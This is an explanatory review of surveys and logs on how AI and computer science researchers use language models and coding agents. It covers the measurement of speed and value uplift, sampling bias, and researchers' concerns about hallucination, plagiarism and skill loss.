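# Surveys of AI and computer science researchers on using language models in their work

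## Who is surveyed, what they are asked, and what an answer can show

Since late 2023, universities, nonprofit groups and AI companies have surveyed AI and computer science researchers about their use of language models such as ChatGPT and Claude, which are AI systems that are trained on text and answer in text or code. The surveyors ask whether respondents use the models to write code, read the literature, draft papers or look for ideas, how often they do so, and how much faster or more valuable their work has become. Recent surveys also cover agents, which are language models set up to carry out a task over many steps, for example by editing files and running programs.

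Most of the respondents are AI researchers, who produce new methods, experiments or findings about AI. Some are professors and doctoral students, and others work at frontier AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable models. Outsiders are interested in their answers because of a possible feedback loop, described in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), in which AI systems find improvements to AI software and the improved systems find more. Capabilities may then grow faster than safety research or public institutions can follow. But a researcher who reports being twice as fast with AI is describing one person's week. Using that report as evidence about the whole field, as readers will be tempted to do, takes several steps, and each can go wrong.

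### A researcher's week

Chan and colleagues divide AI research into four stages. Researchers think of ideas and decide which to pursue. They design experiments, which includes writing and debugging code and putting together datasets. They run the experiments, sometimes on many machines at once, and watch for failures. Then they analyse the results, which may suggest new ideas. Alongside these stages, researchers read papers, attend meetings and set up infrastructure. Since coding assistants arrived, they also prompt the assistants and review and debug the output. Academics also write and referee papers, and teach.

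Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, gives a more detailed list of tasks in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). O\*NET is the US government's database of about 1,000 occupations and the tasks in each. The entry closest to AI R&D, for computer and information research scientists, begins with "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which is too vague for a survey question. Epoch AI lists more than sixty tasks under six headings (decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate) and proposes that surveyors ask researchers how much AI helps with each task.

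Writing code falls under "build", one of the six headings, and is the main reason to separate researchers from software developers in general. A developer often works from a specification, with tests to check the result. A researcher may write a program to find out whether an idea is any good, and writing it faster helps little if the experiment then runs for three days. But much research code is short and disposable, which probably suits a language model better than a large old codebase that a developer has to maintain. It is hard to say in advance which group should gain more, and a figure from one group is a poor guide to the other.

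AI use also varies across the six kinds of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the company's researchers' use of coding agents by Epoch AI's categories. In January 2026, code for research and infrastructure was the largest category. By August, use had grown in every category, with notable increases in technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning still made up very little of what the agents wrote.

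### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for some data. Suppose she works forty hours a week and the dashboard takes her one hour with an agent. By hand it would have taken sixteen hours, and she would not have bothered. It matters little to her project, and she would rate it as worth about two hours of her ordinary work. She works the other thirty-nine hours without AI. Four common survey measures give very different results for this week.

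| Quantity | Definition | The dashboard week |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | The share of respondents who have used a language model at all for a given purpose | She counts as a user |
| Intensity of use | How often, or for how much of their work, respondents use a language model | 1 hour in 40, or 2.5% |
| Speed uplift | How many times longer the same tasks would have taken without AI | (39 + 16) / 40 = 1.375 |
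| Value uplift | How many times more valuable a person's total work is with AI than it would have been without it | (39 + 2) / 40 = 1.025 |

Once nearly everyone has tried the tools, a yes-or-no question about use can't show how much that use is growing. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was nearly universal inside the company but still growing steeply in intensity. In June 2026 the median OpenAI researcher generated more than fifty times as many output tokens (the fragments of words in which a model writes) as in November 2025. This increase doesn't measure benefit, because it counts only what the models wrote and not what the researchers did with it.

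The gap between speed and value is subtler, and it matters more for the argument about AI progress. The researcher built the dashboard sixteen times faster with AI, and her whole week's work would have taken fifty-five hours without it. But without AI, she would have spent her forty hours on other tasks and produced almost as much value. METR (2026) explains the discrepancy by comparing the tasks a person would have done before AI with the tasks the same person does now. The old list doesn't include the dashboard, so AI saves her no time on it and the uplift is 1. On the new list, the uplift is 1.375. The gain in value lies between these two figures.

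Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, prove that this ordering holds for anyone who divides a fixed amount of time among tasks to get the most value from it, provided that doubling all the output doubles the value. This is an old result from the theory of price indices. If one good becomes cheap, people buy more of it, and pricing their new shopping basket at the old prices exaggerates how much better off they are. The exaggeration has no upper limit, and it is worst for what Cunningham and Whitfill call a "Cadillac task", one that a person does in quantity only because AI has made it quick. One of the two began building personal apps once a model could produce a working one in a single attempt. Work that would have taken months now took minutes, but he had written almost no such software before, which is evidence that he had never valued it much relative to the time it required.

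The ordering can fail in practice. METR points out that people divide their time according to where they believe AI helps, and they may be mistaken or may be practising with a tool to benefit later. A speed question can also miss cases where AI makes more valuable kinds of work possible. Value is harder to report than speed, because most researchers can guess how long a script would have taken them but may not know for months, if ever, what it was worth to the project.

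### From one person's speed to the pace of research

Research acceleration is how many times faster a field or a company makes progress because of AI. When AI leaves part of the work untouched, the whole speeds up by less than the assisted part does, and a short formula gives the size of the difference. Let a project take one unit of time without AI. A share p of that time goes to work that AI makes s times faster, and the rest, 1 − p, stays as it was. The project now takes (1 − p) + p/s, so the overall gain is

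1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If half the work goes five times faster, the project takes 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 of its former time, so it goes about 1.67 times faster overall (1/0.6). Even if the assisted half took no time, the project would go only twice as fast. This formula is called Amdahl's law, after a 1967 paper on computers with many processors. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to people working with AI agents, treating routine subtasks as the part that speeds up and human thought about what is new as the part that does not. The maximum overall gain is small when the assisted share is small. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) gives the example of an engineering stage that takes 20% of the time and becomes twenty times faster. The whole job then goes 1.235 times faster, and even infinite speed at that stage would raise this only to 1.25.

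Real weeks have more than two parts. The general formula, given in *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026), divides each activity's share of the time by its speed-up, adds the results, and takes the inverse. Someone who codes for 40% of the week at five times the old speed, writes for 20% at twice the old speed, and does everything else unaided gets an overall speed-up of 1 / (0.08 + 0.10 + 0.40), or about 1.72.

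The shares in the formula must be shares of the original time, which is easy to get wrong when using survey answers. In the case where half the work became five times faster, that half now takes up only a sixth of the time, so a researcher asked today how much of her week goes to it would answer "a sixth". With p at one sixth, the formula gives 1.15 instead of the correct 1.67.

It also assumes that people keep doing the same tasks in the same proportions. METR gives an example with the same numbers in which the proportions change. An engineer spends half of each day writing documents, which take an hour each, and half making code changes, which take five hours each. AI cuts the time for a code change to one hour, and the engineer still divides the day equally. The uplift is 1.67 when measured on the old mix of tasks, which matches the formula, and 3 when measured on the new mix, because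 the four code changes the engineer now makes in an afternoon would once have taken twenty hours. If documents and code changes are both needed, so that value is the square root of the product of their quantities, the value of the same day's work rises by a factor of 2.24.

Individual researchers' answers do not reveal the bottlenecks in their field as a whole. OpenAI reports that its researchers write more code and run more experiments, but it does not expect overall progress to speed up by as much. The tasks that are hardest to automate take up a growing share of people's effort, and computing power limits how many experiments anyone can run. Scientists in other fields describe something similar. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed over 600 of them, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI but also having a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and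 a substantial need to check AI output.

A survey of staff could also understate the acceleration if agents came to run whole projects. METR notes that even a correct figure for each person's value uplift would miss changes in how a company organises its work, and any research that AI systems carry out on their own. The formula describes people who get help with part of a job and does not measure how much those other sources contribute.

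### Answers, logs and trials

Nearly all the figures in these surveys are respondents' own reports of their use or productivity, not measurements. Self-reports are cheap and quick to collect, even at companies that would never let outsiders observe their staff, and they can cover things that no instrument records, such as whether a researcher trusts a model's summary of a paper. Productivity is harder to report accurately. One question that Chan and colleagues suggest for staff surveys is "What percentage speed-up do you experience when using AI tools for this task?" To answer, a researcher has to imagine doing the task without AI, perhaps after a year of never having done so. Chan and colleagues expect errors in both directions, because people may overrate a tool while it is new and then underrate it once they take it for granted. If AI takes over a task entirely, its users may stop thinking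 of the task as part of their job and leave it out of their answers. In one direct comparison of self-reports with measurements, an early-2025 METR trial, software developers overestimated AI's effect on their task times by 40 percentage points on average.

Usage logs record what people actually asked a model to do, so they don't depend on memory. Analysts usually have another model sort the requests into categories, which lets them handle far more material than any questionnaire could gather. In *Science at the Frontier*, for example, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 scientists, all enrolled in one ChatGPT plan for academics. Logs from one product don't cover work done elsewhere, however. They also don't show how the same work would have gone without AI, which is the comparison that matters most for measuring uplift. And people turn to a model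 most readily where it helps most, so time savings estimated from logged requests tend to be higher than the savings on a typical task.

A randomised trial can supply the missing comparison. Experimenters randomly select which tasks a participant may do with AI, then time both sets. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) also used screen recordings, which showed that developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time coding and searching for information, and more prompting, waiting and reviewing. But trials are expensive and cover few people, and agents have made them harder to run. METR (2026) found that some developers were less likely to finish tasks assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. Others could not easily say how long a task had taken because they had worked on something else while the agent ran.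 Even without these problems, a trial of this kind measures the time taken but not the value of the work.

### Who answers

A survey's response rate is the share of the people invited who reply. A low rate distorts the results only if the people who reply differ from those who do not, and AI enthusiasts are probably more willing to spend half an hour on a questionnaire about AI. Suppose surveyors email 10,000 researchers, 2,000 of whom use AI heavily. If 4% of the heavy users and 1.5% of the others reply, the surveyors receive 80 answers from heavy users and 120 from the others. The response rate is 2%, and heavy users make up 40% of the sample but only 20% of the population. Emailing 100,000 researchers would produce ten times as many answers with the same distortion.

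Another weakness of many of the surveys is that they use convenience samples, made up of people the surveyors could reach rather than people drawn at random from the whole population. METR recruited for its 2026 survey through GitHub, academic directories, its own staff and their professional networks, and X. About 2% of the people it emailed responded, while the rate was far higher among its staff and their contacts. The response rate for an open call on social media can't be calculated, because nobody knows how many people saw it. The resulting estimates are probably too high, because METR's respondents reported larger gains the more they used AI. The size of this error is unknown, and the usual margin of error doesn't cover it because that calculation assumes a random sample.

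Comparisons over time are also hard to interpret, because the median answer may rise from one year to the next either because the tools improved or because different people replied. METR wants to ask the same participants its questions again, which would rule out the second explanation and let it compare the gains people forecast with the gains they later report.

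## 2023 and 2024: the first large survey of published researchers

In November 2023, about a year after ChatGPT's release, Liao, Antoniak and colleagues began emailing published researchers to ask how they used language models. *LLMs as Research Tools* (2025) reports the answers of 816 people, most of whom replied in January 2024 and all by April. The team calls this the first large-scale survey of verified research authors. It covered every academic field, but 40% of the respondents who named a field worked in computer science, so the results also show how computing researchers differed from other researchers at the time.

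### Who replied

The team emailed 107,346 people with verified profiles on Semantic Scholar, an academic search service where researchers can claim a page that lists their papers. About 1.6% clicked the link, and 71.6% of those agreed to take part, which produced 1,226 responses. The team kept 816 after dropping people who had not got past the first page or had spent less than two seconds on each question. The response rate was 1.1% before this filtering and 0.76% after it.

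Only 635 of the 816 respondents named a field that the team could classify. Of these, 257 were computer scientists, or one for every 418 people emailed. This category included subjects that overlap with computing, such as educational technology, and the team did not report AI researchers separately. Among the respondents who gave these details, 79% were men and 57% had been doing research for eleven years or more.

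With so few replies, the survey's best-known result could be well off. It is that 81% of respondents had used a language model somewhere in their research. Let r be how many times likelier users were to reply than non-users. The share of users among everyone emailed is then

0.81 / (0.81 + 0.19r).

If users were twice as likely as non-users to reply, the true share was 68%, and if they were three times as likely, it was 59%. The survey may also have underestimated use, because people who strongly disliked the models had as much reason to reply as enthusiasts. One respondent called the models "tools for automated plagiarism and data fabrication". If users were half as likely as non-users to reply, the true share was 90%. For comparison, the usual margin of error for a random sample of 816 people would be about three percentage points.

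Semantic Scholar has records of its authors' publications and institutions. The team could have linked these to the answers to see, for instance, whether respondents had published more than the people who ignored the email. It decided against this to protect respondents' privacy and relied on what people chose to report about themselves.

Other surveys put adoption in 2024 lower, though they covered AI tools in general and had different respondents. Digital Scholarship's *AI Adoption Jumps to 84% Among Researchers* (2025) gives 57% for that year, and Elsevier's *How AI is transforming researchers daily work* gives 37%. Because these figures differ by twenty points, no single adoption figure from this period should be given much weight.

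190 Research Blog's *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence in Research* describes a June 2024 survey in Germany with a better claim to be representative. Chugunova and colleagues invited every employee of the Max Planck Society and the Fraunhofer Society, two large research organisations. They received complete responses from 6,215 researchers, who were broadly representative of the two organisations' research staff. But they too asked about AI tools in general, across all fields, so their survey is more useful as a model for sampling than as a source on computer scientists and language models.

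### Six kinds of use

Liao, Antoniak and colleagues divided the uses of language models in research into six categories. Information seeking includes searching the literature. Editing means improving text the researcher has already written, while direct writing means having the model produce the text. Ideation and framing covers finding ideas and shaping an argument. The fifth category is data cleaning and analysis, and the sixth is data generation, which includes simulations and synthetic data.

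For each category, respondents said how often they used language models, on a six-point scale from "never" to "very frequently". They also rated, from 1 to 5, the benefit, risk and acceptability of that use and, separately, how comfortable they would be disclosing it to peers and to reviewers. A respondent who completed every category gave 36 answers.

Respondents judged risk by considering the models as they were, with their known faults, but judged acceptability by imagining future models that no longer made things up and always credited the sources of copyrighted text. Anyone who still found a use unacceptable was therefore objecting to more than poor accuracy or missing credit.

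To compare groups, the team had to allow for the fact that six ratings from one person are not six independent pieces of evidence. Someone who chooses "very frequently" for everything supplies six high ratings but is still one person. The team used a linear mixed-effects model, which treats each rating as a sum:

rating = baseline + task + group + person + noise.

The task term accounts for editing being more popular than data generation across all respondents. The person term accounts for an individual's habit of giving high or low ratings. The group term is the remaining average difference between groups such as computer scientists and biologists. To compare how often people in different fields used language models, for example, the team had 3,810 ratings (635 people times six categories). Without the person term, the model would have treated these almost as if they came from 3,810 people.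 The team also required stronger evidence than usual before calling a difference significant, because anyone who tests many differences at once will find a few by chance.

### What researchers used the models for

The six categories differed greatly in popularity. The ratings are averages on the five-point scales, and the team gives only a bound for some of them.

| Category | Frequency of use | Benefit | Risk | Acceptability |
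|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | 49% at least occasionally | 3.2 | 3.2 or more | 3.4 or more |
| Editing | 45% at least occasionally | 3.4 | 2.5 | 3.4 or more |
| Ideation and framing | Intermediate | 2.6 or less | 3.2 or more | 2.9 |
| Direct writing | Intermediate | 2.6 or less | 3.0 | 3.4 or more |
| Data cleaning and analysis | 69% never | 2.6 or less | 3.2 or more | 2.96 |
| Data generation | 73% never | 2.6 or less | 3.2 or more | 3.4 or more |

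Of the 816 respondents, 660 (81%) had used a language model somewhere in their research, but many of them had only tried one or used one now and then. Even for information seeking, the most popular use, slightly fewer than half of the respondents used a model at least "occasionally".

The most common task was fixing grammar and awkward phrasing, and almost half of all respondents had used a model for it. More than a quarter had used one for every task listed under information seeking. In the two data categories, respondents reported using models more for analysis than for simulation or synthetic data. Most use was therefore connected to preparing a paper, and respondents wrote in their comments that they preferred to give models small, routine jobs. Some described broader use, and one who used models for many purposes reported doing the same work as before, but much faster. The ratings did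 not cover time saved, so comments like this are the survey's closest evidence on speed uplift.

The six categories did not include programming, which is a serious gap in the data on computing researchers. The nearest category was data cleaning and analysis, and some people probably counted their analysis scripts there. But a researcher who used GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as the user types, to build a new system had no obvious place to report it. Some respondents mentioned programming in their written comments. One wrote, "I basically code using CoPilot + GPT now, often for research glue code", meaning the short programs that connect larger pieces of software. Another valued the models for pointing out existing Python packages and getting the syntax right. So the 69% who never used a language model for data cleaning and analysis may include many who used one to write code,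 but the survey did not measure how many.

These answers describe the chat assistants of late 2023 and early 2024. Researchers typed or pasted in text, read the reply and copied out the useful parts. It made sense to use such a tool to fix a clumsy paragraph but not to work with data. Some respondents already had larger roles in mind. Their descriptions ranged from "a custom Wikipedia page" to "an end-to-end AI researcher", though the second was far from typical. By March 2026, Raffel (2026), in *How LLMs could be used to make research better, rather than worse*, described a growing consensus that the models had gone from "sometimes useful" to "often fully autonomous", especially for software engineering. A Gemini model was running experiments for him as he wrote. The earlier survey's low figures for data work are a poor guide to what researchers would do with tools of that kind.

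### How computer scientists differed

Computer scientists did not report using language models more than researchers in other fields. This is surprising, since they presumably had the easiest access and the most technical knowledge, and many of them study the models for a living. Part of the reason is probably that the team asked about reading, writing, ideas and data, which are common to all fields, but not about coding, where computer scientists were most likely to differ. The survey could also have missed a modest difference because it included only 257 computer scientists. The result is weak evidence that they used the models no more than others overall, and very little evidence about their use for code.

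Researchers in different fields did differ in what they considered acceptable. On the five-point scale, computer scientists rated editing with a language model 0.57 points more acceptable than social scientists and humanities scholars did, and data generation 0.53 points more acceptable than natural scientists and engineers did. The team suggests that the models may seem more normal in computer science because so much of the field's current research is about them.

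Computer scientists were also more willing to tell others about their use, as their average ratings for comfort with disclosure show.

| Field | Telling peers | Telling reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 4.07 | 3.91 |
| Social science and humanities | 3.52 | 3.42 |
| Biology and medicine | 3.37 | 3.21 |

These differences are statistically significant, but answers varied far more within each field than between fields, and many biologists were more comfortable than many computer scientists. The standard deviation, a measure of the spread of individual answers, was between 1.39 and 1.65 in each case, while the largest gap between two fields was 0.70.

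The disclosure ratings also affect how far to trust the other answers. People who feel awkward about using a language model may not report it in a questionnaire, and one respondent gave "academic shame" as a reason for not disclosing use. If computer scientists felt less shame, they probably under-reported less, so the true difference in use between them and other researchers would be smaller than the reported one, or even reversed. The survey has no usage logs to test this.

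### Junior and senior researchers

In the abstract of the November 2024 preprint, the team writes that non-White, junior and non-native English-speaking researchers report both using language models more and benefiting more from them. The results in the body of the paper support only part of this. Non-White researchers reported more frequent use across all six categories, with an average of 2.68 against 2.06 for White researchers. Non-native speakers reported more use only for editing. The team found no significant difference in use by years of experience.

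Researchers with up to three years of experience rated the perceived benefit of language models at 3.20 on average, and those with eleven years or more rated it at 2.76. The most senior group also found editing and data analysis with a language model less acceptable than researchers with four to ten years of experience did, by 0.34 and 0.46 points respectively. The team notes in its discussion that the differences in use between junior and senior researchers are not significant, but in its conclusion it again lists junior scholars among those who use the models more.

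Junior researchers may still have used the models more. Only 11% of those who gave their experience, about 70 people, were in the most junior group, so a real difference could easily fail to reach significance. But the abstract presents greater use by junior researchers as a finding, which the data do not establish. The data do support the claim that junior researchers saw more benefit.

Even the difference in benefit may have little to do with seniority, because junior respondents also differed in field and ethnicity. Of the 66 most junior respondents who gave a field, 37 were computer scientists. About 65% of respondents in the other three groups of fields had eleven or more years of experience, compared with fewer than half of the computer scientists. Non-White respondents were also more junior on average than White ones. The main form of the team's model included only one background trait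 at a time, so the effect attributed to experience may partly reflect ethnicity, and vice versa. A model with experience, field and ethnicity together would have helped separate their effects, although some of the combined groups would have been very small.

The preprint also reports the same estimate, 0.4187, and the same p-value, 0.0004, for two different comparisons: how much benefit junior and senior researchers saw in general, and how much non-native and native speakers saw in editing. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large arising if the groups did not differ.) An exact match on both numbers is almost certainly a copying error. The junior and senior averages are 0.44 apart, close to the estimate, so the editing figure is more doubtful.

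### Benefit, risk and use

People who saw more benefit in a use reported it more often, and people who saw more risk reported it less often. The relationship with benefit was stronger. The team measured both with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair and is 1 if they always agree, −1 if they always disagree, and near 0 if they are unrelated. Tau was 0.62 between frequency of use and perceived benefit, so, leaving ties aside, the answer with the higher benefit rating also had the higher frequency in roughly four pairs out of five. Tau was −0.40 for risk and 0.39 for acceptability. Comfort with disclosure was more weakly related to frequency of use, at 0.23 for peers and 0.18 for reviewers.

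Perceived benefit correlated more strongly with use than perceived risk or acceptability did in all six categories. The differences were smallest for direct writing, where tau was 0.58 for benefit, 0.41 for acceptability and −0.40 for risk. Respondents rated information seeking riskier than direct writing, but it was the most common use. One respondent explained that a model that invents sources can still help with the middle steps of a search, when the difficulty is finding the right words for a topic.

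The survey can't establish that researchers will adopt whatever proves useful and put up with the dangers. The team writes that perceptions had a "significant impact" on use, although it asked about both at the same time. Seeing a benefit may lead people to use the models more, but heavier use may also lead them to discover benefits or want to justify the habit. The risk and benefit ratings also come from somewhat different sets of people, because respondents could say that they were unsure or had never used a model for the task. Of a possible 4,896 ratings (816 people times six categories), the team had 3,410 for risk but only 2,738 for benefit. Those who rated the benefit were probably more experienced users than those who rated the risk.

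The written comments on benefits were mostly about editing, reviewing the literature and saving time. Fairness was also a frequent theme, which the team had not expected. Non-native English speakers said they spent less effort polishing their prose, and one who had received negative comments from reviewers wrote that the tools now made it possible to improve the writing. Others mentioned researchers in poor countries who cannot afford an editing service, or people without programming skills who could now analyse data.

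### What worried them

In their comments on risks and ethics, respondents most often mentioned hallucination, plagiarism, fabricated results and a decline in diligence. Hallucination occurs when a model states something false as if it were fact, sometimes convincingly enough to fool an expert. Plagiarism worried respondents partly because users could commit it by accident, since they cannot tell where a model's sentences come from. Fabrication included presenting synthetic data as the results of an experiment nobody had run.

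Respondents also worried about long-term effects. One compared the loss of research skills to people who stop learning to drive because they have self-driving cars, and then have to take the wheel when the car can't handle a situation. Another feared that peer review would be overwhelmed by papers that "read somewhat fluently but are shallow, unoriginal, uninteresting". Some expected the models to pull everyone's ideas towards the average. Several pointed out that the danger depends on how much the user already knows, because an expert can catch mistakes that a beginner will miss. This is in tension with the finding that the least experienced researchers saw the most benefit.

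The average risk ratings were milder than these comments. People who write comments usually hold stronger views than those who only tick a box. The team describes every category except editing and direct writing as "very to extremely risky", but the averages for those categories start at 3.2 on a scale from 1 to 5, just above the midpoint. Respondents rated ideation and framing (2.9) and data cleaning and analysis (2.96) as the least acceptable uses, even when they imagined a model that made nothing up and credited its sources. Accuracy can't have been their only objection, and some presumably felt that choosing an idea or interpreting data was the researcher's own job. Women, non-binary people and others who did not identify as men rated the models as less acceptable than men did (3.24 against 3.60), but the groups did not differ significantly in how much they used them.

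Of the researchers who answered the question, 55% said their view of the benefits and risks would depend on whether a model came from a company or from an open-source or non-profit group. Of the 386 who explained their answers, 228 preferred open-source or non-profit models and 11 preferred commercial ones. Those who preferred open-source or non-profit models gave reasons that included mistrust of companies' incentives and the need for reproducible research. A company can retire a model at any time, and other researchers may then be unable to repeat an experiment that relied on it.

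Respondents trusted their own judgement more than their colleagues'. They described using the models for limited, low-risk jobs such as editing, and feared that others were having whole papers written. The team connects this to two known effects in psychology: most people consider themselves better than average, and most believe that the media influence others more than themselves. A less charitable explanation is that some respondents did more with the models than they admitted, and self-reports alone cannot show which explanation is right.

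In *I'm categorizing LLM as a productivity tool*, Kapania, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked more closely at how researchers in human-computer interaction, the part of computer science that studies how people use computers, handle the ethics of using language models in their own projects. Research in this field often involves human participants, which raises a problem of consent that editing a paper does not. A researcher who pastes an interview transcript into a chat assistant shares a participant's words with a company, which the consent form may not have mentioned.

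Kapania and colleagues note that the field has long debated new research technologies, going back to videotape in the early 1990s. They nevertheless call for changes beyond individual good conduct. They want researchers to involve the boards that review studies on human subjects, redesign informed consent and offer training in the ethics of these tools. They also want academic incentives to give more weight to ethics.

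## August and September 2025: researchers at AI companies describe their work and their expectations

When Liao and colleagues ran their survey in early 2024, most respondents were using chat assistants. By August 2025, AI companies also sold coding agents, and their own staff were among the first to use them every day. That month Anthropic (2025) asked 132 of its engineers and researchers how they used Claude, its language model, and published the results as *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*. In August and September, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from companies, universities and nonprofits for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Anthropic's study mostly covers work people were already doing with AI, while the interviews cover what might follow if AI systems took that work over.

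### How Anthropic questioned its staff

Anthropic posted the questionnaire in several internal Slack channels, which brought in 68 replies. It also picked 20 research and product teams from the organisation chart and sent direct messages to five to ten people in each. Of the 207 people it messaged, 64 (31%) replied. The first 53 people to respond also gave interviews.

The 31% response rate is far above the 1.1% that Liao and colleagues achieved by email, but it covers only half of the sample. The other half volunteered after seeing a post, so no response rate can be calculated for them. Choosing the fastest responders probably skewed the interviews further towards people with a lot to say about Claude.

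Anthropic published the 24 questions in its *Claude at Work Survey* as well as the results. The first is for the respondent's name. Most numerical questions offer five bands, from 0–20% to 80–100%. For productivity there are eight options, from "I get less done than before" to more than 100% more done "in the same time". Staff answered for the present and, from memory, for twelve months earlier. They also forecast how much of their work would involve Claude a year later and how much of it they could hand over to Claude, but Anthropic did not publish the forecasts.

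"More done" refers to quantity, so someone who wrote three times as many scripts could honestly pick the top option even if the extra scripts were useless. For the earlier date, staff estimated their use of "Claude/other AI tools", but for the present they estimated only their use of Claude. If some of them still used other companies' models in 2025, their total use of AI grew by more than the published figures suggest.

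### Debugging, reading code and building features

Respondents rated how often they used Claude for eleven tasks, nearly all of them parts of programming. Debugging was the most common use, with 55% using Claude for it every day, followed by understanding existing code (42%) and implementing new features (37%). Respondents used Claude least often for high-level design, data science and front-end work (building the parts of a program that users see). Anthropic suspects that people do the design work themselves and that data science and front-end tasks come up less often.

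The list did not include reading papers, drafting them or choosing experiments, though respondents could name other tasks in a text box. Liao and colleagues had left out programming, so the two surveys barely overlap and can't show a trend from 2024 to 2025.

Anthropic also analysed 200,000 sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, from February and August 2025. Over those six months the tasks became harder and Claude worked for longer without help.

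| Measure | February 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average difficulty, from 1 (a basic edit) to 5 (weeks or months of expert work) | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Longest run of actions without human input, average per session | 9.8 | 21.2 |
| Human messages per session | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Sessions that implemented new features | 14.3% | 36.9% |
| Sessions on code design or planning | 1.0% | 9.9% |

Because of how Anthropic sampled the sessions, the last two rows describe the mix of tasks, not the total amount of each. By August, building features was the most common task in the logs, while debugging was the most common in the survey. Both results can be right because the survey figure counts people who do a task at least once a day and the logs count sessions, so a few people who build features all day can account for a large part of the logs.

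The logs also provide the only published comparison between research and engineering teams. The pre-training team, which helps train Claude, used 54.6% of its sessions for new features, and much of that work was running extra experiments. The alignment and post-training teams used Claude Code for front-end work more than any other teams did, often to chart their data. The security team used nearly half of its sessions to understand code.

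Respondents to Anthropic's survey placed themselves on a scale from "all research" to "all engineering" and gave their years of experience in software engineering, from less than three to more than fifteen. Anthropic published no breakdown of the results by either measure, so it is unknown whether its researchers gained more than its engineers, or its junior staff more than its senior staff. With only 132 respondents, any modest difference would have been hard to detect anyway.

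### A 50% gain, and work that nobody would have done

On average, staff reported using Claude in 59% of their work and getting 50% more done because of it. They put the figures for a year earlier at 28% and 20%. Anthropic correctly describes this as more than a doubling of both, but the second figure measures the gain from using Claude, not total output. A person who goes from 1.2 to 1.5 times their unassisted output gets 25% more done than the year before.

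The average also depends on the value assigned to the top option, which has no upper limit and was chosen by about 14% of respondents. Counting each of those answers as a 110% gain instead of 200% would lower the average by almost 13 percentage points.

As supporting evidence, Anthropic reports that merged pull requests (changes accepted into the shared code) per engineer per day rose by 67% when its engineering organisation adopted Claude Code. This measurement doesn't depend on anyone's memory or mood. But a pull request can be a single line or a whole new system, and the figure covers engineers, so it isn't enough to confirm what the researchers in the sample said about themselves.

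Staff also rated how Claude changed the time they spent and the volume of work they produced on each type of task. On average, they reported slightly less time and considerably more output in almost every category. But some people spent much more time on tasks when they used Claude, because they had to clean up its code or work out what it did. Others spent longer because they persisted with problems they would once have abandoned. The question about volume lists "plots made per unit of time" as an example, so some answers may describe speed, in which case the two sets of ratings partly measure the same thing.

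A more serious complication is that, by staff estimates, 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done without it. Their examples included interactive dashboards, documentation, extra tests, and exploration that would not have been worth doing by hand. METR's imagined researcher with her dashboard is an example of such work.

A rough calculation shows how much work that would not otherwise have been done affects the estimated productivity gain. Suppose an employee would finish 100 units of work without Claude and finishes 150 with it. If 59% of the 150 involves Claude, that is 88.5 units, and 27% of those, or about 24, are work that nobody would otherwise have done. The remaining 126 units are work that someone would have wanted done anyway, a gain of 26%. If each of the 24 new units is worth half as much as an ordinary unit, the total gain in value is 38%.

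This calculation multiplies averages across people and treats shares of work as shares of output, so it shows only the rough size of the effect. The 27% may be too high because the lowest band runs from 0 to 20%, with no separate option for "none". Averaging the midpoints of the bands would count a person with no new work as having 10%.

Some of the new work is trivial, such as the 8.6% of Claude Code sessions spent on what Anthropic calls "papercuts", small annoyances that staff would normally leave alone. But one researcher described running many copies of Claude at once, each trying a different approach to the same problem, and compared this to having "a million horses" rather than a faster car. Anthropic didn't ask staff what the new work was worth, but if the pre-training team's extra experiments improved the next model, they may have mattered more than all the hours saved on debugging.

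### What they handed over and what they kept

More than half of the respondents said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work to Claude. Some took the phrase to mean that the work needed no checks, others that it needed only light ones. Under either interpretation, people still supervised most of the work that involved Claude.

Staff handed over tasks that were easy to check, separate from the rest of a project, or dull. On average, they said 44% of what they did with Claude was work they wouldn't have enjoyed. One sent "throwaway" debugging or research code straight to Claude but kept anything conceptually difficult. Small jobs were often not worth handing over, because explaining the context took longer than doing them. People also kept design decisions and work that called for "taste", where they reported the smallest gains.

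Many expected the boundary to move. One engineer compared it to using Google Maps, at first only for unfamiliar routes and eventually for the daily commute. Figures from the following year suggest that it moved fast. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that AI did 1% of the company's R&D work under only broad human supervision in March 2026, and 26% by August. These figures are not directly comparable with the survey, but they show a weakness in its bands, since 1% and 19% would both have counted as "0–20%".

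### What worried them

In the interviews, several staff also said they thought their skills were fading. Someone who tracks down a hard bug by hand reads a lot of unrelated code and learns more about the system, but this happens less when Claude finds the bug directly. One respondent used to explore every setting of a new tool and could discuss it with teammates from memory, but now had to ask an AI.

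Anthropic calls one consequence the "paradox of supervision". Staff need coding skill to check Claude's work, but relying on Claude may weaken that skill. A security engineer described one of Claude's proposals as "really smart in the dangerous way", like the work of a talented beginner, and said only an experienced person would have recognised the problem. Some staff now sometimes solve problems by hand to maintain their skills. Others were untroubled. One said they had lost engineering skills but no longer needed them, and another doubted that programming would ever go back to what it had been.

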